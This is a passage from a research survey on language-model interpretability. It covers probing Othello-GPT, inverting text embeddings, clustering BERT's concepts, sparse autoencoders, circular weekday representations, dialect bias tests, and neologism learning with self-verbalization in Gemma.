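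Selectivity seems more useful as a warning than as a measurement. A low value means that the probe could have scored well by memorising, but doesn't show whether it did.

### When the analyst chooses the wrong category

The clearest example of the opposite error comes from a model trained on game moves, not on ordinary language. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as GPT, on 20 million games of the board game Othello. Each game was a series of random legal moves, written as a list of squares. The model's vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. The training text did not describe the board, the colours of the discs or the rules.

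Othello-GPT's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also trained it on data that left out all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 percent, so memorization alone cannot explain the model's accuracy.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contained the state of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20 percent, compared with about 27 percent for the best linear probe on an untrained network. Probes with an intermediate layer got the error down to 1.7 percent on the trained network, but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained one. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

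In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the same network again, replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". They counted black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered turns and white discs as "mine" on even-numbered turns.

| Probe and labels | Best accuracy in any layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear, black / white / empty | 75.0 |
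| With intermediate layer, black / white / empty | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 99.6 |

The first two moves of a game show how the labels differ. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays C5, which turns D5 black, and White replies at E6, which turns E5 white.

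| Square | Turn 1, after Black plays C5 | Turn 2, after White plays E6 |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, mine | black, yours |
| D5 | black, mine | black, yours |
| E4 | white, yours | white, mine |
| E5 | black, mine | white, mine |

The disc on D4 stays black throughout, but its label switches from "mine" to "yours". The disc on E5 changes colour and stays "mine".

Algebra shows why the linear probe failed on colours. Suppose one coordinate, m, is 1 when the disc on a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", and another, t, is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe would need weights u and v and a constant c that make um + vt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), require u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white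 cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), likewise give c < 0. No choice of u, v and c satisfies both conditions. A probe with an intermediate layer can separate the colours because it can in effect multiply m by t.

Over a 60-move game, discs cover an average of about 54 percent of the squares. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would therefore score 46 + 27 = 73 percent. The linear probe scored 75 percent, so it had learned almost nothing about colour, even though the network's activations encoded the position almost perfectly.

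Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. They changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the corresponding direction to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.72 without the change to the activations. Li and colleagues had already achieved a similar result, 0.12 errors, with a more complicated procedure based on their larger probes. They were therefore right that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but labelling discs by colour made the representation look more complicated than it was.

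Nanda and colleagues admit that "mine" and "yours" are the obvious categories in hindsight. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are classed this way, so a network that uses these categories needs to learn it only once. People watching a game see black and white discs, and researchers started with those categories. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model.

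They give the example of a model that computes gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Such a model might have a unit that stores the squared distance. A linear probe on that unit would predict squared distance perfectly but distance badly, so whether the representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the analyst considers natural.

Late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board does, so the network may have simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are left. Other networks trained on Othello also seem to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy by a method that needs no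 labelled examples.

Wrong labels are unusually easy to correct in Othello. A short program can work out the true board after every move, so researchers can test any set of labels they think of, and there was an obvious alternative to try. Nobody has such a program for the meaning of a sentence. When a probe for a grammatical or semantic category fails on a language model, the model may lack the distinction, or it may encode a closely related one that would seem just as obvious in hindsight. When a probe succeeds, the warning from Pierucci and colleagues about methods that start from a human category still applies. Methods that group activations first and then compare the groups with parts of speech depend less on the analyst's first guess.

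### Recovering the text itself

Researchers can also test an embedding without choosing a category to look for, by trying to reconstruct the original text from it. They can check the reconstruction against the original, whereas a verbalizer's description of an activation has no correct answer to compare it with.

An early study, from 2020, recovered between 50 and 70 percent of a sentence's words, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered passages word for word from embeddings of whole texts, the kind that search systems store. Their method starts with a guess at the text and repeatedly revises it to bring its embedding closer to the target.

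| Embedding model | Length of text | Exact matches (%) | Word overlap (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0 | 99 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 60.9 | 96 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.0 | 84 |

One of their examples is a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had his name and profession right, but the wrong date and place of birth. By the third round, the only mistake left was a missing comma in the date. The embedding of that version had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target, and adding the comma raised it to 1.00, so the target embedding encoded a comma that most readers would not notice.

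Exact recovery becomes much rarer as texts get longer, although most of the words are still recovered. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, while many embedding models accept thousands. Seputis, Langerak and their co-authors repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and got nearly the same figures: 94 percent exact matches at 32 tokens for GTR-base and 8.1 percent at about 81 tokens for ada-002. They also found that the method depends heavily on the text length it was trained for. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8 percent of 32-token texts exactly. On several collections unlike the training data, their scores were well below those Morris and colleagues reported.

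They also tested the method on leaked passwords, which are strings with no clear meaning. It recovered 36 percent of the easy passwords and 4 percent of the hard ones from the OpenAI embeddings, and none from GTR-base. Even these low rates are informative, because an embedding that stored only meaning would store little about such a string.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, introduced a method that doesn't require training a separate recovery model for every embedding model, but it recovers text less precisely. On 32-token texts, word overlap was between 50 and 60 on the same 0-to-100 scale, and the reconstructions tended to preserve the subject and the main facts but not the wording.

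Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method of Morris and colleagues to newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization, ranged from 9.8 percent for code snippets to 47.4 percent for health questions and instructions. They used far fewer rounds of revision than Morris and colleagues, so their lower recovery rates do not mean that newer embeddings hold less information about the text.

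They also had a language model paraphrase 800 instructions. The method recovered the exact text of 24.5 percent of the originals and 19.8 percent of the paraphrases. If the embeddings recorded only meaning, the two versions would have been indistinguishable.

Text recovery has the same problem that control tasks address in probing. A recovery model is a language model, so it can fill gaps with likely wording, just as a large probe can memorise labels. Questions about health often begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may be why they were the easiest to recover. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not run the method without an embedding, or with the wrong one, to see how much it could guess. But guessing is a poor explanation for the results on names and dates. Morris and colleagues recovered 89 percent of the full names from embeddings of clinical notes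 in which other researchers had inserted invented names.

### Information that nobody uses

There is a mathematical reason to expect that the whole text can be recovered from a language model's activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts almost never give the same activation at their last token. For any two texts, the distance between these activations depends on the model's parameters. In standard models every step of the computation is analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. The distance is therefore either zero for all possible parameters or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume, much as a line on paper has no area. It can't be zero for all of them, because some choices of parameters give the two texts different activations. A model with randomly chosen initial parameters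 therefore has zero probability of starting in the set where the activations match, and the proof shows that training does not move it there.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last activations of 100,000 texts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They also recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each perfectly from GPT-2 Small, using the activation at every position. The last activation alone identifies the text in principle, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the text from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the difficulty for GPT-2 as computing the only text that fits the activations.

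Nikolaou and colleagues see their theorem as a sound foundation for probing, because a probe that fails cannot have failed for lack of information. But the theorem also makes a probe's success less impressive, because it holds even for a network with random parameters, before any training. A model that has learned nothing about language preserves the text as completely as a trained one. Parts of speech, sentiment and the number of words since the last comma can all be worked out from the text, so the information is present in both models. Hewitt and Liang had already pointed out that if a representation loses nothing, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A useful result has to show more than that the information is present. It might show that a simple probe can read the information from the trained model but not from an untrained one, or that changing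 it changes the output, as in the Othello experiments.

Embeddings can contain information that search systems don't need. Seputis and Langerak reduced the precision of the numbers in embeddings to 8 bits each. In one collection of debate arguments, the quality of search results stayed at 0.281 on a standard scale, while a score for how closely the recovered text matched the original fell from 59.1 to 19.0. The recovery method had relied on fine differences in the numbers that did not affect search quality, though a method trained on rounded numbers may still recover some of the lost detail.

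## Studies that start from the model's own groupings

Analysts can have a program sort a model's activations into groups and then look for what the members of each group have in common, whereas probing requires them to choose a category in advance.

### Clustering words in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues clustered the representations of words in a twelve-layer version of BERT. They started with 250,000 sentences of news, or about 5 million tokens. Their clustering method compares every pair of points, and 200,000 points already make 20 billion pairs and need about 400 gigabytes of memory. They therefore kept only about 210,000 tokens, discarding words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and grammatical words such as "the" and "of". As a result, the study doesn't show how BERT groups grammatical words, whose representations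 Ethayarajh had found to vary most with context.

For each remaining word, the researchers saved the activation in every layer, taking the average where BERT had cut the word into pieces. They then clustered each layer separately:

1. Put every occurrence of a word in a group of its own.
2. For each pair of groups, calculate how much the spread within groups would grow if the two merged.
3. Merge the pair for which it would grow least.
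4. Repeat until 1,000 groups are left.

For groups A and B, the growth in spread is

n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × |c_A − c_B|²

where n is the number of members in a group and c is their average position. In the toy example, merging the two percentages costs ½ × 1² = 0.5, and so does merging the two sums of money. The resulting pairs are 4 units apart, so merging them costs 1 × 4² = 16. Adding the verb "rose" to either pair would cost about 76. The numbers therefore all come together before any of them joins a verb. The order of the merges forms a tree, in which percentages and sums of money are siblings.

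The last layer of BERT contained two sibling clusters of this kind. One held decimals from phrases such as "9.6%" and "2.4 percent", and the other held decimals from phrases such as "9.6 billion Euros" and "2.4 million dollars". As in the toy example, "money" could still be the wrong label. BERT uses the words on both sides of a number, so the second cluster might contain any numbers that come before "million" or "billion", including the 2.4 in "2.4 million people".

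The researchers chose the number of clusters by judgement because two standard methods gave unreliable results. They settled on 1,000 to avoid too many very large groups and too many with fewer than five different words. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of clustering to seven models in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* and report that their results do not depend much on the number of clusters.

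### What the annotators could name

Annotation by hand is expensive, so Dalvi and colleagues had people examine only a random 279 of the 1,000 clusters in the last layer. Three annotators saw the words in each cluster and the sentences they came from. They decided whether the cluster was meaningful and, if it was, gave it one or more labels.

Annotators judged 243 of 279 clusters (87.1 percent) meaningful. For 187 clusters they also considered the sibling cluster, and in 142 of those cases the two formed a meaningful larger group. The annotators needed 174 different labels, 152 of which concerned meaning, such as ice hockey, wine, sea animals and *Game of Thrones*.

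The study measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.61 on whether a cluster was meaningful. The observed agreement was 91.7 percent, but most answers were "yes", so chance alone would have produced about 79 percent. Kappa and observed agreement were both calculated by comparing each annotator with the final answer, reached after resolving disagreements. Since the annotators' own answers helped determine the final one, they may have agreed with each other less often than with the final answer.

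The 87.1 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same annotators would find a meaning in random groups of words.

### Comparison with linguistic categories

To compare all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, the researchers tagged the words automatically and counted a match when at least 90 percent of a cluster's tokens had the same tag.

| Scheme | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
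|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| Roles in a formal grammar (CCG) | 87 |
| Position in a phrase | 63 |
| WordNet, a database of word meanings | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequences | 20 |
| LIWC, a set of psychological word categories | 15 |
| Shared endings | 5 |

A cluster that fails to match a tag may still be an ordinary grouping. One failed because it contained verbs in several forms, and the scheme has a separate tag for each form. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that matched rose from 30 to 50 percent. A match can also hide the difference between two clusters. The percentages and the sums of money count as two matches, but both match the same tag, the one for cardinal numbers.

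In the seven models Sajjad and colleagues studied, 43.6 to 72.4 percent of clusters matched at least one human category. Two multilingual models had the highest figures, partly because they cut words into smaller pieces and so group many words by shared letters. XLNet had the lowest figure, yet it outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks. A high match rate therefore doesn't show that a model is better or that it organises language by meaning as people do.

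Some clusters in BERT reflect social categories that grammatical schemes don't include. One grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline that praised welfare staff for finding an error in disability benefits and didn't indicate anyone's sex. Another contained names the annotators labelled Muslim, including a "Musa" from a list of footballers who had been booked. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a program deciding on loans should not rely on such information, but clustering alone can't show whether a program does.

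They also used the annotated clusters to build a larger dataset, BERT ConceptNet. Assigning new words to the nearest cluster worked badly because the clusters had irregular shapes, so they trained a classifier instead. It had a precision of 75 percent on held-out data, and they kept only the assignments it made with at least 97 percent confidence. This gave them 997,195 labelled words from 2 million further sentences. Researchers can use these labels to train probes for categories that came from BERT. In a first trial, 19 units were enough to identify the Muslim names, compared with 74 for the general category "person". But the 2,748 examples of Muslim names contain only 106 different names, so a probe could have memorised many of them.

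### The clusters nobody could name

The 36 remaining clusters might be machine concepts, and Dalvi and colleagues allow that BERT may learn relations people cannot comprehend. But the clusters could also come from the clustering method. It assigns every word to a cluster, even words that are not especially close to any others. Stopping at 1,000 clusters can also combine two familiar groups that would be separate at 1,100.

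The annotators may also have missed the meaning of some clusters. A list of cricketers' surnames, for example, could look meaningless to someone who does not follow cricket. The guidelines recommended answering "don't know or can't judge" when a group was not understandable at all, but the published totals have only two categories, meaningful and non-meaningful. The 36 may therefore include clusters that the annotators were unsure about.

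One way to narrow this down is to check whether a cluster persists when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, did this for models trained on computer programs. They compared the clusters before and after changes that don't affect what a program does, such as renaming variables. They measured overlap as the number of members two clusters share, divided by the number that belong to either. It averaged about 0.71, and fell as low as 0.53 when they reordered statements. The clusters were fairly stable, but an average doesn't show whether the ones without a clear meaning were less stable than the rest. If they were, noise would be the more likely explanation.

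In one of these models, CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters in the last layer (94 percent) matched a syntax category at the 90 percent threshold. In BERT, 30 percent matched a part of speech. Programming languages have exact grammars, and symbols such as "==" almost always have the same function. But the 328 clusters matched only 36 different categories. Many clusters therefore shared a category, which could not explain how they differed.

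The researchers also had a language model label the clusters by what the code does. They reduced 1,724 initial labels to a list of 43, and 21 clusters ended up under "Unclear Behavioral Role". Some clusters mix elements such as error handling, control flow and the use of names, which no single label covers, so an unclear role may be a shortcoming of the list. The labeller also needed to see the surrounding code. Without it, a model described "<" as an opening bracket where it marked a restriction on a type.

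### Robins, penguins and the edges of categories

Even when a model's groups match human categories, the items within each group may be organized differently. People consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin compared with a penguin as a bird. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychological studies from the 1970s.

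The researchers first clustered the items into as many groups as there were human categories, then measured how well the groups matched those categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores averaged about 0.45 for vocabulary embeddings and about 0.55 for embeddings from each model's best layer. BERT-large scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Even Word2Vec, an older system with one fixed list of numbers per word, did about as well as recent models.

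Shani and colleagues tested typicality by checking whether the words for more typical items had embeddings closer to that of the category name, for example whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. The correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. They conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure. This may be right, but the test covers only one way of encoding typicality. A model could represent it along some other direction, just as late layers still distinguished the two senses of "bear" after similarity scores had fallen.

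They make a further claim, that models compress information more efficiently while people preserve more nuance. It rests on a score that adds two quantities, with lower totals counting as more efficient:

score = bits needed to name an item's group + average squared distance from the group's centre

The distances in the score come from the model's own embeddings, which puts human groupings at a disadvantage. In the toy example, sorting the four number words by use gives two groups of two, which takes 1 bit. Every point is 0.5 from its group's centre, so adding the squared distance gives a score of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A person who sorts the words by digits also gets two groups of two, but every point is now 2 from the centre, so the score is 1 + 4 = 5. The person's grouping is just as simple and scores worse only because distance is measured in the model's space. Shani and colleagues used a clustering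 method that chooses groups to keep these distances small, so the advantage of the model's clusters is largely built into the comparison. The score also had no reliable relation to how well models did on a standard test of knowledge.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Clustering assigns each occurrence of a word to a single group, although the 9.6 in "9.6%" is a number, a percentage and perhaps a sports score gone wrong in the same sentence. A sparse autoencoder can represent several properties at once. It is a small network that rewrites an activation or embedding as the sum of a few items, called features, from a long list that it learns during training. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) computes:

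z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the original list of numbers. The table W_enc gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any remaining negative scores with zero. The result, z, records how strongly each feature is active. Each feature also has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The second line multiplies the directions of the active features by their strengths and adds them up to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The three b terms are learned constants. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible by reducing

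loss = |x − x̂|²

Training uses no labels. Another version replaces the TopK step with a penalty of λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), added to the loss, to discourage the network from using many features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

In the toy example, four features would be enough: "number" at (1, 0), "verb" at (−1, 0), "percentage" at (0, 1) and "money" at (0, −1). With k = 2, the activation (6, 2) is 6 × "number" + 2 × "percentage". With k = 1, these features could at best give (6, 0), an error of 4. Training would instead favour a feature pointing toward (5.5, 2), which reconstructs either percentage with an error of only about 0.03, and another pointing toward (5.5, −2) for money. There would then be no feature for numbers in general. The activations are the same, so the features depend partly on how many the analyst allows per activation.

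After training, analysts usually show a language model some texts that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly or not at all. They ask the model what distinguishes the two groups and use its answer as the feature's label.

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on some tasks where the concept is known in advance. In one comparison across 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used their features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is expected because a reconstruction loses information. They think sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that researchers could not have specified beforehand, even though such a concept may be entirely familiar once someone sees it.

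### Unexpected patterns in headlines and speeches

Movva and colleagues tested this use with HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome. They applied it to three collections: pairs of headlines for the same article, with data on which one attracted more clicks; restaurant reviews with star ratings; and speeches in the US Congress, labelled by party. They trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts and selected the 20 features that best predicted the outcome. A language model then generated three candidate labels for each feature, and the researchers kept the one that best separated 100 texts that activated the feature strongly from 100 that activated it weakly.

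A feature may predict clicks while its label does not, so they worked out how much can be lost in the translation. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, ignoring its sign, for an outcome between 0 and 1. They prove that

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ is small when the label and the feature pick out nearly the same texts. Suppose a feature has S = 0.20, 95 percent of the texts that fit the label activate the feature, and 90 percent of those that activate the feature fit the label. If the label and the feature each apply to at most a tenth of all texts, δ is at most 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, and the label must have an S of at least 0.09. If the weaker of the two percentages were 80, δ could be 0.22 and the guarantee would disappear.

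The main test used texts not used in training or selection. A language model marked which texts fitted each label, and the researchers checked whether the marks predicted the outcome after controlling for the other 19 labels. They required p < 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20). Of the 60 labels, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods.

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question or mentioned environmental problems got fewer. An older study of speeches in Congress had found that the phrase "oil companies" was more typical of Democrats, but the phrase alone doesn't show what the speakers thought of the companies. The corresponding HypotheSAEs label was about criticising oil companies. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 labels passed. When these were added to the older study's phrases, the chance of correctly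 ranking a random pair of speakers from different parties rose from 61 to 74 percent.

People had overlooked these patterns but could easily name them. However, the held-out test evaluates only the labels, not the features. As Peng and colleagues point out, once researchers have a label, they can apply it directly to texts and ignore the activations. The findings about headlines are more trustworthy as a result, because they hold even if the autoencoder was unreliable. But a label could also describe its feature badly and still pass, so success on this test is only indirect evidence about what the embedding encodes.

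A label may also predict an outcome only because it is correlated with something else. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step so that researchers can account for background variables they choose. Other studies apply sparse autoencoders to AI-written text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists ways chatbots' answers differ, from polite offers of further help to corrupted characters. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for cues that distinguish AI-written text from human writing.

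### Weekdays in a circle

Labelling features one at a time can miss how they relate to each other. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features by the similarity of their directions. They then rebuilt the activations from each group's features alone and plotted the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

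A sparse autoencoder is likely to represent a circle as many features spread around it. Two directions would be enough to describe every point, but both would have to be active at once, which sparsity discourages. An analyst could correctly label the features "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on without noticing that they form a circle.

A circle suits weekday arithmetic. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day d can be placed at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)). Sunday is then as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, whereas on a straight line Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. Adding four days means turning by four sevenths of a circle, which takes Saturday to Wednesday without a special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues changed the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on such problems, and report that both models use the circles to solve them.

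They also concluded that the circle represents time continuously, because describing a time as "early" or "late" in a day shifted the activation toward the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. In tens of thousands of excerpts from the web, the activations clustered around the seven days, with none in the gaps.

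Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the time of day mostly in a separate direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the circle. For a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it in a direction off the circle that separated late from early times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

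The circle was a real discovery, but people then made another mistake in interpreting it. They were used to clock faces, where every point between two marks is a time, so they naturally read the gaps between the weekdays in the same way.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition also combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, and it differs from the schoolbook method in the model's own explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using features from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. According to Peng and colleagues, the active features included one for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a result ending in 5.

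The rough estimate and the last digit are enough to determine the answer because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, it has to be 95. The path that computes the last digit needs only 6 + 9 and can discard the 1 that a pupil would carry, because the estimate already covers the tens.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a related scheme in which a model adds numbers on several circles in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders of the sum after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. A sum of 4 would give the same remainders, so the model needs more information to get 14. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, but few people would think of adding 6 and 8 this way.

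Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Experiments that changed the activations confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme in advance.

### Finding groups and reporting them

These methods can find a group, a feature or a circle without human labels, but researchers have needed labels to report what they found. Dalvi and colleagues count a cluster as a discovered concept only if people can say what its members have in common. Peng and colleagues define a concept in practice by its description in ordinary language, and call a feature interpretable when its values follow a single concept. HypotheSAEs tests features only through their labels, so a feature that predicts clicks well but has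 no good short description would probably show up as a failed hypothesis.

Nearly all the successes in this literature are therefore things people could name once they saw them, which is the bias Pierucci and colleagues warned about.

The classifier behind BERT ConceptNet can find new members of a cluster from examples alone, without a name for the cluster, so it could in principle extend a cluster that nobody understands. But the published dataset uses the 174 labels that the annotators could supply.

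## Experiments on signals that models respond to and people overlook

Behavioural experiments test whether a model acts on a distinction, which can't be shown by finding a group or feature in its activations. Researchers change something in the input that readers would ignore or misjudge, then check whether the output changes. If it does, the model uses that difference, even if people have no name for it.

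### The same message in two dialects

An early experiment of this kind adapted the matched-guise test, a method dating from 1960 in which people hear the same passage in two accents or dialects and then judge the speakers. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts, such as tweets, in African American English or Standard American English and asked for predictions about the writers. In one version, the Standard American English texts were translations of the African American English texts, so both carried the same message.

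In an invented example, a model reads either "She be working late" or "She usually works late" and then completes a sentence about the writer's character. If it gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the first text and 0.01 after the second, it associates the word twice as strongly with the first dialect. Averaging such ratios over many pairs shows which traits the model links to each dialect.

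The models judged writers of African American English more harshly, including in hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal cases. The models showed little bias when asked about race directly, so an evaluator who relied on direct questions would have missed the problem.

Later work complicates this contrast. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model tested was also negative about African Americans when the prompt named race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias when a model rates both dialect versions of a text together than when it rates each separately.

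The result also depends on how well the texts match. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the test to housing decisions and two Nigerian varieties of English, using 260 sentences in four versions each. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them, but these versions may still reflect how a model renders Nigerian English more than how Nigerians write it.

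### One new word in a frozen model

People recognise dialects easily, even if they forget to test for them. Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to coin words for machine concepts led to the discovery of a less familiar kind of signal. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and then asked it what the words meant.

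Each new word is a token with its own embedding, a list of numbers that starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. Training adjusts only this list, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The word appears after a question, in a request such as "Give me a ~short answer". The name "~short" is for the researchers' convenience, since the model receives only the embedding.

The training set used 700 questions, each sampled three times, which made 2,100 examples. A stronger model wrote the desired answers, following instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". Each example also had a rejected answer that showed Gemma's usual behaviour. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

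G(y) = ln p(y | x) now − ln p(y | x) before training

so that G measures how much likelier the answer has become. Training reduces

loss = −ln σ(β[G(desired) − G(rejected)]) − ln σ(βG(desired))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a constant. The first term rewards favouring the desired answer over the rejected one. The second rewards making the desired answer likelier in its own right. Before training both gains are zero, and the loss is 2 ln 2, or 1.39. With β = 0.2, a gain of 10 for the desired answer and a loss of 5 for the rejected one would bring it down to about 0.18.

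Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven behaviours and tested them on 100 other questions. They measured success as

share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

Gemma's answers normally averaged 787 words, and the training answers for the new word "~short" averaged 90. With "~short", Gemma's answers averaged 54 words. That drop of 733 words was 105 percent of the 697-word gap between its normal answers and the training answers.

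### The model's own description of the word

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to explain each word, a method they call self-verbalization. In one version they asked for synonyms. In another they asked twelve open questions, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a single instruction. Gemma had seen no descriptions of the words during training, so it could easily have made up its answers.

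The researchers checked them with a plug-in test. They replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's synonym or the longer description, and measured how much of the gap the replacement closed.

| Behaviour | New word (%) | Long description (%) | First synonym (%) | Best synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
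| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

The individual results behind these averages vary widely. Much of the synonyms' success comes from the single-sentence word, and without it the average for the first synonym would fall from 25 to 15 percent.

Some synonyms seem to describe the word that the embedding started from. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single". Training gave its embedding a new effect on answers, but Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The best of them closed only 5 percent of the gap.

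The long descriptions worked better, but perhaps partly because they contained examples of the behaviour. The questionnaire included the request for, for example, a flattering answer, so Gemma often flattered the questioner while describing the word. Gemini could have inferred the behaviour from these examples, even where Gemma's explanation was wrong. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which appeared repeatedly in many of the replies.

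A description can also pass the plug-in test without capturing what the word does. The word for wrong answers was trained on answers that were factually incorrect or otherwise flawed, but its description included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. A judge that only scores how wrong an answer is will rate gibberish highly, and this description scored 127 percent. The test shows that a description has a similar measured effect to the word, but not that the two mean the same thing.

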